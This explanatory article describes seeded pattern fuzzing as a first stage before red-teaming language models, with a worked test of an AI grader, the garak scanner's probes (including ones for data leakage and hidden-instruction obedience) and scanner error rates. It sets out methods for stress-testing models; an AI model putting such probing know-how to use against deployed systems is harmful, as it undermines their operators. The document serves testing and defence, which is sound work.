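# Seeded pattern fuzzing as a first stage before language-model red-teaming

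## What fuzzing, seeds and red-teaming are

Fuzzing, or fuzz testing, means running a system on many computer-generated inputs and checking each result automatically. Programmers have used it on ordinary software since the late 1980s, mostly to find crashes and security holes. Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail, and people or language models can do it. Testers now apply both methods to language models, agents (language models that act through software tools) and automated graders, which score the work of people or other programs.

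### A system, an input and an oracle

The system under test is whatever the tester probes, such as a calculator program or a chatbot. The tester gives it an input, then uses an automatic rule, called an oracle, to determine whether the result counts as a failure.

Hypothesis is a Python library that generates test inputs. Hypothesis' *The Encode/Decode invariant* uses it to test a published run-length encoder, which shortens a string by storing each character with the number of times it repeats, so that "aaab" becomes three a's and one b. A second function decodes the result, and the one-line oracle checks that decoding an encoded string returns the original. A programmer testing by hand would probably try a few words, perhaps some with double letters, and see them all pass. Hypothesis generated an empty string, and the encoder crashed because its last step stores the character its loop read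 most recently, and on an empty string the loop has read nothing.

The tutorial then fixes that fault and introduces another by deleting the line that resets the count when the character changes. This time the program doesn't crash, but the string 110 comes back as 1100, and only comparing it with the original exposes the error. A fault like this, which makes software break its intended rules without crashing, is called a logic bug.

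A tester who had checked only for crashes would have found the empty string and missed 110. The crash check is still popular because it needs no description of what the program should do. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, illustrates the drawback with a Java compiler that would pass even if it printed the Gettysburg Address in Latin instead of code, as long as it did not crash. The crash check is close to useless for language models, since a model that gives a terrible answer still runs normally. The tester has to write down an expectation that a program can check, such as that a grader gives no marks for a blank answer.

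Research definitions of fuzzing tend to focus on security. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, a survey by Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), defines fuzzing as running a program on inputs sampled from a space that extends beyond what the program expects, and reserves "fuzz testing" for the search for security violations. Testing graders and agents requires the broader definition, because they often fail by giving wrong scores or breaking instructions. The survey also notes that the sampling need not be random, so a program that works through a fixed list of odd inputs is also fuzzing.

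### Where fuzzing came from

Programmers fed absurd input to programs before the practice was called fuzzing. Douglas McIlroy, one of the early Unix developers, recalled that Dennis Ritchie, a creator of Unix, once fed a single 2,000-character line to every program in the main program directory, and many crashed. Nobody was surprised or felt moved to fix the programs, according to McIlroy's recollection, which McVoy (2022) quoted on a Unix history mailing list.

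The name "fuzz" dates from 1988. Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was working from home over a telephone line during a thunderstorm when noise on the line added stray characters to his commands and crashed common Unix utilities. He turned the problem into a class project and, according to the university's *Foreword for Fuzz Testing Book*, chose the name to suggest random, unstructured data. Three groups of students attempted the project, but only Lars Fredriksen and Bryan So managed to crash anything.

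Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) report the results in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, which *Communications of the ACM* published in 1990. Their generator produced streams of up to 100,000 random characters, with or without unprintable characters and zero bytes. They ran it against 88 utilities on seven versions of Unix, though on one version they tried only a single program. The oracle checked whether the program had crashed or hung. On each of the six systems they tested broadly, between 24% and 33% of the utilities failed. IBM's AIX had the lowest failure rate, but only barely, and 12 of its 49 utilities failed even though it had been through commercial product testing.

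The researchers also traced the crashes to their causes. Many came from programs that ran past the end of an array or used a bad pointer, and one came from the same programming practice that the Internet worm of 1988 had exploited to break into computers. The method was crude but found faults that mattered, though Miller and colleagues acknowledged that they could not estimate how many bugs any given program still contained. Wisconsin researchers repeated the tests on other systems over three decades. In 2020 the original simple tools still found many failures, often of the same types as in the earlier studies.

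### Templates, variations and coverage

Most programs immediately reject input made of purely random characters. The Fuzzing Book, an online textbook with runnable code, sends 100 random strings to a calculator program. Nine produce no error message. Nearly all the others produce syntax errors, so the arithmetic that follows the syntax check gets almost no testing.

One remedy is to generate inputs from a template. For a database, the template might keep the words of a valid query fixed and fill the fields with random contents, so that the query passes the first check and reaches the code that executes it. The other remedy is mutation, which randomly changes pieces of an existing valid query. According to *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (2021), mutation is easy to set up because it needs little or no description of the input's structure, while generating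 inputs from a formal description can test more deeply but typically takes far more time and expertise.

Recent tools make this distinction less clear, and language models have reduced the set-up work. In *Typed Template Fuzzing*, Maltsis and Winterer (2026) use a language model once, before testing, to label each expression in existing programs with its type and the variables available at that point. A plain program then swaps expressions for others of the same type. On average, 96% of the resulting programs are valid. In six months, the method led to reports of 135 bugs in compilers, databases and other targets, 128 of them previously unknown. No language model runs during testing, so this still counts as a mechanical stage, meaning one in which no language model chooses or writes the inputs during the run.

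A separate choice is whether the fuzzer learns anything from the runs it has already made. Blind fuzzing, which the literature calls black-box, sees only what goes in and what comes out. Guided fuzzing usually relies on coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests have executed. The fuzzer records which parts of the code each input reached, keeps any input that reached something new, and makes further variations of it. Because it sees only part of the program's internal workings, researchers call it grey-box. (White-box fuzzers analyse the program's logic in full, which is more powerful and much slower.)

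*Code Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, from the SWEN90006 course notes, shows how much the feedback can help. Its small example program checks four characters one at a time and crashes only on the input "bad!". A fuzzer that generates random four-byte strings has a 1 in 2³² chance, about 1 in 4.3 billion, of hitting that input on each try. A guided fuzzer that starts from "good" and replaces one random byte with a random value has a 1/4 × 1/256, or 1 in 1,024, chance of changing the first letter to "b". Its chance of doing so at least once in *n* tries is 1 − (1023/1024)ⁿ, which passes one half at about 710 tries. The fuzzer then detects the new path, keeps "bood", and repeats the process for the next letter. It should reach the crash within some thousands of tries.

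The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing* makes a similar comparison, with 30,000 inputs for each method. The blind fuzzer, also starting from "good", reached two statements of the test program. The guided fuzzer reached four in almost the same time, about a third of a second. Its collection of kept inputs grew from "good" through "bo" and "baof" to "bad4u", so the run ended one character short of the crash.

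The advantage depends on partly correct inputs taking a different path through the program from entirely wrong ones. If the same program compares all four bytes in one step, every wrong input follows the same path, and the guided fuzzer does no better than the blind one. A language model runs much the same code whatever the prompt contains, so code coverage is of little use as a guide. A tester who wants feedback must find some other signal, such as a score for the reply.

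High coverage can also mislead. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes a web-server function that a fuzzer ran 1,910 times without finding a fault. The function subtracts a value supplied by the client from a number, then divides by the result, which is zero when the client's value is exactly 4,312. Although the fuzzer covered that line many times, it never tried that value.

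### Two meanings of "seed"

The word "seed" has two unrelated meanings in this subject, and both appear constantly.

A random seed is the number that starts a random number generator. Computers produce "random" numbers by a fixed calculation, so the same seed gives the same sequence and therefore the same test inputs. Miller's original tool let the user set the seed to make tests repeatable. A tester who finds a failure can share the generator and its seed, and a colleague can reproduce the failing input.

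A seed input is a starting example that a fuzzer varies to make new inputs. In the contest above, "good" was the seed input. Manès and colleagues use "seed" to mean a seed input, which they describe as commonly well-structured. A single run can use both a seed input, which the fuzzer starts from, and a random seed, which determines the variations it makes.

Running the same inputs again can give a different result. *SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, lists other sources of randomness in a test, including the order in which the operating system schedules processes, the clock and shared files. A language model usually adds another because it picks its words partly by chance, so the same prompt may fail in one run and pass in the next.

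### Red-teaming by people and by models

A person who red-teams a system can read its code, documentation or replies, guess where it is weak, test the guess, and drop it if it turns out to be wrong. A model red-teamer is a language model that does the same work. A fixed program only applies patterns that someone worked out beforehand.

The divide-by-zero fault is easier to find by reading the code than by fuzzing. Someone who reads the line can see a subtraction in the divisor and quickly work out which value would make it zero, whereas the fuzzer needed luck to hit that value.

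Miller's study contains an early example of researchers forming a hypothesis from a fuzzing result. One machine-made string crashed the C shell, a program that reads typed commands, on one type of computer. The researchers found that the shell copied the user's text into an error message, then passed the message to a printing routine that interprets certain characters as formatting codes. Based on this explanation, they wrote a worse input by hand, designed to make the routine pad a number to hundreds of millions of characters, and it hung most versions of the shell. The automatic tests produced every other crash or hang in the study, as well as the clue that led to this one.

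An adaptive attack changes in response to the particular system or defence it faces. A fixed list of inputs is not adaptive, because it stays the same whatever the system does. Coverage-guided fuzzers are partly adaptive. They respond to the program, but only through a rule written in advance (keep inputs that reach new code), and they cannot replace that rule if it is the wrong one.

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their stated goal. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many tries count as one attempt. If a single input works 1% of the time and each try is independent, 100 tries succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The same attack on the same system would therefore have a reported success rate of 1% if researchers count each try separately, and about 63% if they count 100 tries as one attempt.

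### The practice under examination

The practice uses these methods in a fixed order. In the first stage, a plain program works from a set of patterns, which are input templates with adjustable parameters and a stated expectation about the result. It fills them in with repeatable random numbers, runs thousands of the resulting inputs and flags every result that breaks an expectation. It may also rerun known-failure probes, which are inputs that testers kept because they once broke this system or a similar one. Next, a model red-teamer receives the first stage's failures and looks for problems the patterns did not anticipate. People step in where needed, for example to settle whether an odd result is really a failure or to examine a part of the system that neither stage reached.

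Whether fuzzing should come first depends on how much work it takes, what it finds and what it misses. Generating an input takes almost no work, but when the system under test is a language model, the model also has to reply to each input, and someone has to write the patterns and oracles. The failures found may be numerous without being serious. What fuzzing misses is the hardest of the three to judge from the fuzzer's own records. GStreamer, a widely used media library, had been under continuous fuzzing for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. The fuzzers had been reaching only about 19% of its code.

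## How seeded patterns are built, run and replayed

The first stage can find only the kinds of failure that its patterns describe, so most of the human work goes into writing them. Running them takes only a short program. Suppose, for example, that a school uses a language model to mark short science answers out of 2 and wants to test this grader before relying on its marks. The testers have a bank of 40 questions, each with a correct answer made of two points worth one mark each, and a wrong answer that contradicts it. They write 12 patterns and run each one with 500 random seeds, for a total of 6,000 runs.

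### The parts of a pattern

One of the school's patterns gives the grader two contradictory answers at once. Written out, its template, parameters and expectation are:

```
pattern "contradiction", version 1
  template:     [one answer] [filler] [joiner] [the opposite answer]
  parameters:   question  any of the 40 in the bank
                order     correct answer first, or wrong answer first
                joiner    nothing, "Also,", "However," or "In other words,"
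                filler    0 to 5 neutral sentences from a list of 30
  expectation:  the mark is below 2
```

The expectation comes from the school's marking rules, under which an answer that contradicts itself cannot earn full marks. The generator is the code that turns the pattern and a random seed into one concrete answer:

```
function contradiction(seed):
    rng      = new random number generator started from seed
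    question = rng.pick(bank)
    order    = rng.pick(correct first, wrong first)
    joiner   = rng.pick(joiners)
    n        = rng.pick(0 to 5)
    filler   = n sentences, each chosen by rng.pick(neutral sentences)
    return the question, and the answer put together from these parts
```

Every random choice comes from `rng`, so seed 317 always gives the same answer. The design is at least as old as QuickCheck, a testing tool for the programming language Haskell. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) defines a generator as a function that takes a random seed and returns a value, and builds complicated generators by combining simple ones.

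The contradiction pattern can produce about 8 billion distinct answers, although most differ only in filler. A person can write such a pattern by hand or have a language model draft it before testing begins, and the stage is mechanical either way.

### Three kinds of expectation

The most direct expectation is a fixed correct mark, such as 0 for a blank answer to any question. The tester has to know that mark in advance, which is easy for a blank answer but hard for a vague or half-right one.

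Comparing two marks avoids that difficulty. A tester may not know whether a vague answer deserves 1 or 2, but does know that typing it in capitals should not change the mark. Other expectations allow a change in one direction only. If a student adds a correct point to an incomplete answer, the mark may rise or stay the same, but it must not fall. CheckList, a method for testing language software, uses the same three kinds of expectation.

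The school's 12 patterns include all three:

| Pattern | What the random numbers choose | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Empty answer | Question, sort of blank (nothing, spaces, line breaks and so on) | Mark is 0 |
| Question copied back | Question, capitals, punctuation | Mark is 0 |
| Correct answer to a different question | Both questions | Mark is 0 |
| Two contradictory answers | Question, order, joiner, filler | Mark is below 2 |
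| Correct answer from the bank | Question | Mark is 2 |
| Extra spaces and line breaks | Answer, where the spaces go | Same mark as before |
| Capitals changed | Answer, which words change | Same mark as before |
| Correct answer plus padding | Question, padding, its position | Same mark as before |
| Two points in reverse order | Question, joiner | Same mark as before |
| Wrong answer plus padding | Question, padding, its length | Mark must not rise |
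| One correct point removed | Question, which point | Mark must not rise |
| Missing correct point added | Question, which point | Mark must not fall |

Seven of these patterns compare two marks, and a broken grader that gives every answer a 1 would pass all seven. It would fail all of the fixed-verdict patterns except the contradiction one, so a pattern set needs both kinds.

### Running the patterns and keeping a log

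The program that runs the patterns, called the runner, is a pair of loops:

```
for each of the 12 patterns:
    for seed = 0 to 499:
        case    = pattern.generate(seed)     # one answer, or two to compare
        marks   = the grader's mark for each answer in case
        verdict = pattern.check(marks)       # PASS, FAIL or UNREADABLE
        log pattern, pattern version, seed, grader version, case, marks, verdict
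```

Five patterns need one mark per run and seven need two, so the 6,000 runs take 9,500 calls to the grader.

The runner needs the UNREADABLE verdict because a language model does not always reply in the form the program expects. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reports this problem in a pilot study of language models that judge other models' answers. The program could not extract a verdict from about 24% of replies from one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the main study forced the judges to answer in a fixed format. If the school's runner counted such replies as failures, they could easily outnumber the wrong marks. If it dropped them, it would hide a real fault, since the grader is supposed to return a usable mark.

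A large number of runs can include many repeated inputs. If the empty-answer pattern has 40 questions and, say, five sorts of blank, there are 200 possible inputs. Five hundred random draws produce about 184 different inputs, so about 316 of the runs are repeats.

A run can also be new and still test nothing. Claessen and Hughes describe testing a function that inserts an item into a sorted list. QuickCheck generated random lists and discarded the unsorted ones, and the function passed all 100 tests. But short lists are much more likely to be sorted by chance, so in one such run only 19 of the 100 tests used a list with more than one element. They fixed this by writing a generator that builds sorted lists directly. The school's last pattern has a similar weakness. If the grader gives the incomplete answer 0, adding a point to it cannot lower the mark, so the run passes whatever the grader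 does. The log should therefore show how many runs could have failed.

The testers also have to decide whether to use the same seeds every time. If they run seeds 0 to 499 on the old and new versions of the grader, both versions grade identical answers, so the results are easy to compare. But David MacIver, who created Hypothesis, warned in *The pain of randomized testing* (2015) that a permanently fixed seed stops tests from failing unpredictably only by hiding the bugs that other seeds would have found. The school can run the fixed seeds for comparison and a fresh batch to find new bugs, and log both.

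### Replaying and shrinking a failure

Suppose the log contains this record:

```
pattern:   contradiction, version 1        seed: 317
grader:    version of 30 November
question:  Why does ice float on water?
answer:    Ice is less dense than liquid water. Water expands when it freezes.
           I wrote this in class. It is on page 12. We did this last week.
           However, ice is denser than liquid water.
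mark:      2 out of 2     expected: below 2     verdict: FAIL
```

To replay the failure, a colleague calls `contradiction(317)`, sends the resulting answer to the grader and checks whether the mark is 2 again.

The seed alone may not reproduce a failure once the pattern has changed. For example, if someone adds a 41st question to the bank, seed 317 may pick a different question. The runner therefore logs the pattern's version and the full text of the answer. Timing and similar outside influences can also make a replay differ, according to Hypothesis' *Reproducing failures*.

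Most of the six sentences in the failing answer probably have nothing to do with the failure. Shrinking is the automatic search for a smaller input that still fails. The basic method removes a piece, reruns the test and keeps the cut if the failure persists. MacIver (2019) traces this method to delta debugging, which stops when the input is "one-minimal", meaning that removing any single element would make the failure disappear.

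Cutting the text directly would produce a false failure here. If the shrinker deletes the last sentence, the remaining answer is correct and deserves its 2 marks. The oracle still requires a mark below 2, so it reports a failure and the shrinker keeps the cut, even though the grader marked the shortened answer correctly.

Hypothesis avoids this problem by shrinking the random choices instead of the text, a method described in MacIver and Donaldson's *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation* (2020). A generator makes a sequence of choices, and the same sequence always produces the same input. The shrinker edits the sequence, has the generator build a new input from it, and keeps the edit if the new input also fails. It prefers shorter sequences, and between two of equal length it prefers the one with the smaller value at the first place where they differ. The generator builds every input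 the shrinker tries, so a contradiction pattern always yields a contradiction.

For seed 317, the generator made seven choices, which can be written as 17, 0, 2, 3, 8, 21, 4. They stand for question 17, correct answer first, the joiner "However,", three filler sentences, and the numbers of those three sentences in the list. The shrinker changes the filler count to 0, which makes the last three choices unnecessary, and the grader still gives 2. It changes the joiner to 0, meaning no joiner, and the mark is still 2. It then tries a few earlier questions from the bank, but the grader marks those contradictions correctly, so question 17 stays. The final sequence is 17, 0, 0, 0, and the answer is now:

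```
Ice is less dense than liquid water. Water expands when it freezes.
Ice is denser than liquid water.
```

MacIver and Donaldson give a real run of Hypothesis as an example. The imaginary program under test crashes on lopsided trees, in which two neighbouring branches differ in height by more than one. The generator reads one bit at a time, where 1 means "split into two branches" and 0 means "stop here". The first failing tree came from 25 bits and had 12 splits. The shrinker reduced it to 1010100, which has three splits and is the smallest lopsided tree possible. Shrinkers do not always find the smallest failing input, because they try small changes one after another and may stop when no single change improves the input.

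The shortened ice answer makes it easier to form a hypothesis. If a tester moves the wrong sentence to the front and the grader now gives 1, the grader may be ignoring everything after it finds both correct points. Testing such an idea is a job for a person or a model red-teamer.

Shrinking also helps testers sort failures. If 60 contradiction runs fail, many may shrink to nearly the same few sentences, and the testers can treat those as one problem. Trail of Bits' *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About Test-Case Reduction* (2019) adds that before simplifying a failure, a tester often cannot tell whether it is a duplicate, or even a bug. Sometimes the simplified case shows that the specification or the test generator was at fault.

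### One pattern, two jobs

The same pattern can reproduce old failures and generate new inputs. If the testers pin the parameters of the contradiction pattern to 17, 0, 0, 0, it produces the ice answer every time and becomes a known-failure probe. Letting the parameters vary produces contradictions that nobody has tried. A mutation fuzzer can use these as seed inputs and alter them further, or a model red-teamer can read them for clues about where the grader goes wrong.

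Hypothesis supports both uses within a single test. Its *Replaying failed tests* page explains that the library saves each failing input and retries it on the next run before generating new ones. A programmer can also pin specific inputs to run every time alongside the random ones. The documentation recommends pinning any input that matters, because a new version of Hypothesis or a change to the test's code can invalidate the saved failures. Hypothesis does not shrink pinned inputs, so it is better to shrink a failure first and pin the result.

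Weaknesses found later are added to the first stage in the same way. Suppose a model red-teamer finds that the grader gives 2 marks to "It is false that ice is less dense than liquid water and that water expands when it freezes." The testers work out that the denial matters, so it goes into the template. The question and the exact wording of the denial probably do not matter, so they become parameters. The expected mark is 0. This makes a 13th pattern, and the original sentence becomes a pinned probe. From then on, a plain program checks every new version for this weakness, and the model red-teamer can be used to look for others.

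A pinned probe becomes less informative once developers have repaired the system against it. Suppose 60 of the 500 contradiction runs failed, and the school's developers respond by adding the ice answer to the grader's instructions as an example to reject. The ice probe now passes every time, but when the testers run the pattern with 500 new seeds, 45 runs still fail. The repair corrected how the grader handles one answer but did little about the underlying weakness, and the pinned probe could not have revealed this. The probe can still detect whether a later change brings the old failure back.

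Training has the same effect on a larger scale. In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) describe training a small attack model on a public collection of conversations in which people had provoked language models into bad behaviour. They considered the collection somewhat stale as a source of attacks because other developers had already used it to teach their models what not to say. Random parameters delay this effect but do not prevent it. If developers train a grader on thousands of outputs from the contradiction pattern, new seeds will test whether it handles other contradictions of that form, but not whether it handles forms the template cannot produce.

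### garak, a library of probes

The best-known public collection of this kind for language models is garak (Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit), an open-source program. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* lists more than 190 probes in the current version, covering weaknesses such as leaking private data, inventing facts and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Garak can test a bare model or a complete application with tools and safeguards.

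Garak's parts correspond closely to those of the grader test, but it confusingly uses "generator" for the connection to the system under test, because that system generates text. Probes supply the inputs. Each probe is designed to provoke one kind of failure and may send thousands of prompts. Detectors are the oracles and check each response for that failure. Buffs alter prompts before they are sent, for example by lowercasing or translating them. A harness runs the probes and passes the responses to the right detectors. Each run logs every prompt, response and detector result, and records the failures in a separate "hit log". By default, garak requests five responses to each prompt, since a model may fail on only some of them.

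Much of garak is mechanical, but not all of it. Derczynski and colleagues note that many of the built-in probes send prompts according to a set plan, which they say can make an audit brittle and covers only some of the possible inputs. They therefore included adaptive probes. One of these uses a language model to converse with the system under test, choosing each message based on the last reply, which makes it a simple model red-teamer. Buffs that paraphrase prompts during a run by calling a language model also fall outside the mechanical stage. A team that wants to use garak as a first stage has to select probes and buffs that don't rely on a language model.

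Users can configure every garak run differently, and Derczynski and colleagues argue that treating the results as a benchmark score would be pointless. They intended garak for exploring where a system is weak. A team can still compare two versions of its own system if it keeps the configuration and detectors the same.

### False alarms from weak oracles

A FAIL in the log means that the result broke the oracle's rule, but the rule may be wrong. In the grader test, for example, a correct grade may be logged as a FAIL. Copying the question back should earn nothing, unless the question contains part of its own answer, as in "Why does ice, which is less dense than water, float?" Reversing two points should not change the grade, unless the question asks for the steps of a process in order. A sentence on the list of neutral filler may be relevant to one of the 40 questions.

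Even a low false-alarm rate matters when real failures are rare. Suppose 60 of the 6,000 runs (1%) are real failures, and the oracle flags all of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 5,940. That adds about 119 false alarms, so about two of every three flagged runs would be mistakes.

Error rates in practice can be far higher than 2%, because most checks on free text are crude. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured garak's error rates by running 25 of its attack categories against three language models and having both garak's default detectors and a language model judge each of the roughly 23,000 responses. The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 categories, and on more than half in six of them. In one example, a keyword rule counted a refusal as a successful attack.

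To find out which was right, the researchers had another language model check the responses in those 22 categories. Measured against its labels, garak's default detectors were 72% accurate and the model judge was 89% accurate. The checking model agreed with a human annotator on 93% of a sample of 200. Accuracy varied widely by category. In one that tests whether a model goes along with false claims, the default detector was right only 2% of the time. In four categories, the simple rules did better than the model judge. An earlier comparison, *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024), found error rates of up to 37% in garak's detection of successful attacks.

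The first stage remains mechanical with a model judge, since the judge only evaluates results and has no influence on the inputs. Erez and colleagues found that replacing every default detector with a model judge added $5.25 to the cost of a scan, but that replacing just the few worst ones raised accuracy from 72% to about 82% for an extra 15 cents. Accuracy peaked at about 90% with 17 detectors replaced, then fell slightly as the model judge took over categories that the rules handled better.

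Testers can catch some bad oracles before they run the real system. garak includes dummy systems for this purpose, such as one that always returns an empty reply and another that repeats the prompt. The school could write a dummy grader that gives every answer 2 marks. This grader should fail every run of the empty-answer pattern, and if it passes any, the check contains an error. After the real run, a person can read a random sample of both FAIL and PASS results for each pattern, because a weak oracle may miss real failures as well as report false ones.

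### What a random seed does not fix

The same seed always produces the same answer for the grader, but the grader may give that answer a 2 in one run and a 1 in the next.

Part of this variation arises because a language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. The model scores every possible next token and is more likely to pick those with higher scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature zero the model always picks the token with the highest score. Even then, the services that run language models do not reliably return identical replies to identical prompts.

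*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which one model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City", and more differences followed.

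The cause starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, (10²⁰ + 0.1) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab found that the order varies mainly because the number of other users varies. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the software adds numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch, so a tester's result can depend on how busy the server is. Many people had blamed the unpredictable timing of a graphics chip's parallel calculations, but the same calculation on the same chip normally gives exactly the same result.

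These rounding differences are tiny, so they change a token only when the two best candidates are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured this on a small model by running the same text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed in 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), all among the 4% of steps where the two best scores were closest. Nothing changed when they ran the text alone a second time, or when they ran it in a batch with more precise 32-bit numbers.

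Even a rate of 0.19% per token can change many long outputs, because every later token depends on the earlier ones. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had a model write out solutions to school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the solutions differed somewhere between the two conditions. A grader that writes out its reasoning before giving a mark can likewise diverge at many points, though not every divergence affects the mark.

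In their results, one model's scores did not depend on batch size with 512-token passages, but with 256-token passages more than half the steps showed some numerical difference. A tester who checked repeatability only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that there was no problem. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites work by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which the type and number of graphics chips also changed models' outputs at temperature zero.

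Some model services let the user set a random seed for the model itself. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), this seed controls the randomness in picking tokens, but numerical differences need a separate remedy. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that at temperatures above zero, the effect of rounding is significant for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and negligible for those that are almost certain or almost impossible.

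The separate remedy is software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab used it to get 1,000 identical replies to the Feynman request, but in a speed test it took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a program for running language models on one's own machines. Commercial services have less reason to offer it. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a single request for a repeatable reply forced the whole batch onto the slower software and cut the server's output by 56%. A school that buys its grader from such a service will probably have to accept some variation.

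The amount of variation to expect depends on the model. Ayyagari had four model judges compare pairs of answers at temperature zero, ten times on identical input. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict 0.13% of the time on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 5% to 10% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was about 5% overall, but about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict changed at all. The study used a single cloud platform and did not establish the causes, though near-ties between tokens would produce this concentration of changes in close comparisons.

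For the grader test, this means some "must not change" patterns will fail even when the grader has no real weakness. Suppose the grader departs from its usual mark 5% of the time, always to the same neighbouring mark. Two marks for the same answer then disagree with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%. The school runs its four such patterns 2,000 times in total, so it would see about 190 false alarms. If instead one answer in ten has an equal chance of getting either of two neighbouring marks and the rest always get the same mark, the average departure is still 5%, but the number of false alarms falls to about 100.

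Repeated runs deal with most of this. The testers can mark each answer several times and compare the most common marks. Ayyagari recommends at least five repeats for published comparisons. In Yagubyan's *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two OpenAI models judged 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, and on average it took 11 trials for the majority to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability. That was a harder test, because it used a temperature of 1 and pairs selected for similar quality, with the order of the answers shuffled between trials. Five repeats may well be enough for a grader at temperature zero, except on borderline answers.

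The school can run everything once and repeat only the failures, since repeating all 6,000 runs ten times would be wasteful. If 240 runs fail, ten repeats of each add 2,400 runs instead of 60,000. The testers should use only the repeats to estimate how often an answer fails, because they selected it for failing the first time. They will miss some answers that fail occasionally but passed on the first run, although other seeds of the same pattern may reveal the same weakness.

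Checking a repair also takes repeated replays. If the ice answer used to get 2 marks in only 30% of runs, a single replay would pass 70% of the time even without a repair. Ten passes in a row would happen by luck only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰).

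## Theory of when cheap blind tests should come first

A blind test generator works fast but spends many of its runs on inputs much like ones it has already tried. A method that analyses the system before each test repeats itself less but takes longer per test. In *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* (2014), Böhme and Paul calculated how much longer the analysing method can take before blind testing does better on average. They extended the analysis in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (2015).

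### Böhme and Paul's model

The model divides all possible inputs to a program into *k* groups. Either all inputs in a group reveal the same error or none reveals any, so one test is enough to check the group. The tester does not know in advance which groups contain errors. The model also assumes that there are finitely many possible inputs and that the same input always gives the same result.

Random testing picks each input with equal probability. Each test takes 1 unit of time, and many tests may come from the same group. The systematic method picks a group at random from those it has not yet tested, but each test takes *c* units because of the extra analysis. Both times include generating the input, running it and checking the result. The systematic method is an ideal, since no real tool can locate the groups exactly.

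The first goal is to reach a "degree of confidence" *x*, which here means the share of all inputs that belong to groups already tested. If *x* is 90% and no test has failed, the program works correctly on at least 90% of its inputs. Böhme and Paul prove that random testing should reach *x* first whenever

c > 1 / (e · x · (1 − x))

where e is about 2.718. At 90% confidence the right-hand side is about 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, the systematic method may therefore take at most 41 milliseconds per test, or it will probably finish second.

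There is a shorter route to this bound than the published proof:

1. In *n* units of time the systematic method tests *n*/*c* of the *k* groups. It chooses them at random, so on average they hold a share *n*/(*ck*) of the inputs, and the method reaches *x* at time *ckx*.
2. Random testing misses a group that holds a share *p* of the inputs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. That group adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected untested share. The amount is small for a large group, which some test soon hits, and for a tiny group, which holds few inputs anyway. It is largest when *p* is about 1/*n*, and even then it is at most 1/(e*n*).
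3. With *k* groups, the expected untested share is at most *k*/(e*n*). It falls to 1 − *x* by the time *n* reaches *k*/(e(1 − *x*)).
4. The systematic method is slower if *ckx* is greater than *k*/(e(1 − *x*)). The *k* cancels, which leaves the bound.

With 100 groups and a goal of 90%, for example, the systematic method needs 90 tests and random testing needs at most 368. At 10 milliseconds per test, random testing takes at most 3.68 seconds, so it is faster if the systematic method takes more than about 41 milliseconds per test.

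Because *k* cancels, the bound is the same for small and large programs. If the analysis takes longer on larger programs, random testing must become more efficient beyond some program size.

The bound also favors the systematic method, because the actual break-even point can be much lower. If all the groups are the same size, the two methods break even at *c* = −ln(1 − *x*)/*x*, which is 2.6 at 90% confidence. At 99% confidence the bound is 37, but the break-even point never exceeded 7 in Böhme and Paul's simulations, which used 1,000 groups and four distributions of group size.

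Random testing can do much worse if the goal is to find as many errors as possible in a fixed time. In one simulation, a few huge groups held nearly all the inputs, and most of the 20 errors were in tiny groups. After 10,000 tests, random testing had found fewer than 3 of the 20 errors on average. The systematic method could take 100 times as long per test and still find as many. Blind testing is therefore good for checking common behaviour quickly, but it is poor at finding errors that very few inputs trigger.

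Seeded patterns and language-model red-teamers fit this theoretical model only loosely. Random testing in the theory can eventually reach every input, but seeded patterns can reach only the inputs their templates produce. Real red-teamers also repeat themselves and miss things, unlike the theory's ideal systematic method.

Language models also break the assumption of identical results, so one passing test does not show that the whole group would pass. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that about 5.5% of replies were safety failures in repeated runs of fixed prompts on a small Gemma model, even at temperature zero.

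### When to switch

Random testing finds new groups more slowly as it proceeds, because more of its tests land in groups it has already tested. The systematic method keeps a steady pace. Böhme and Paul's hybrid starts with random testing and switches to the systematic method once the expected time to the next new group exceeds *c*, because from then on the systematic method should discover more per unit of time.

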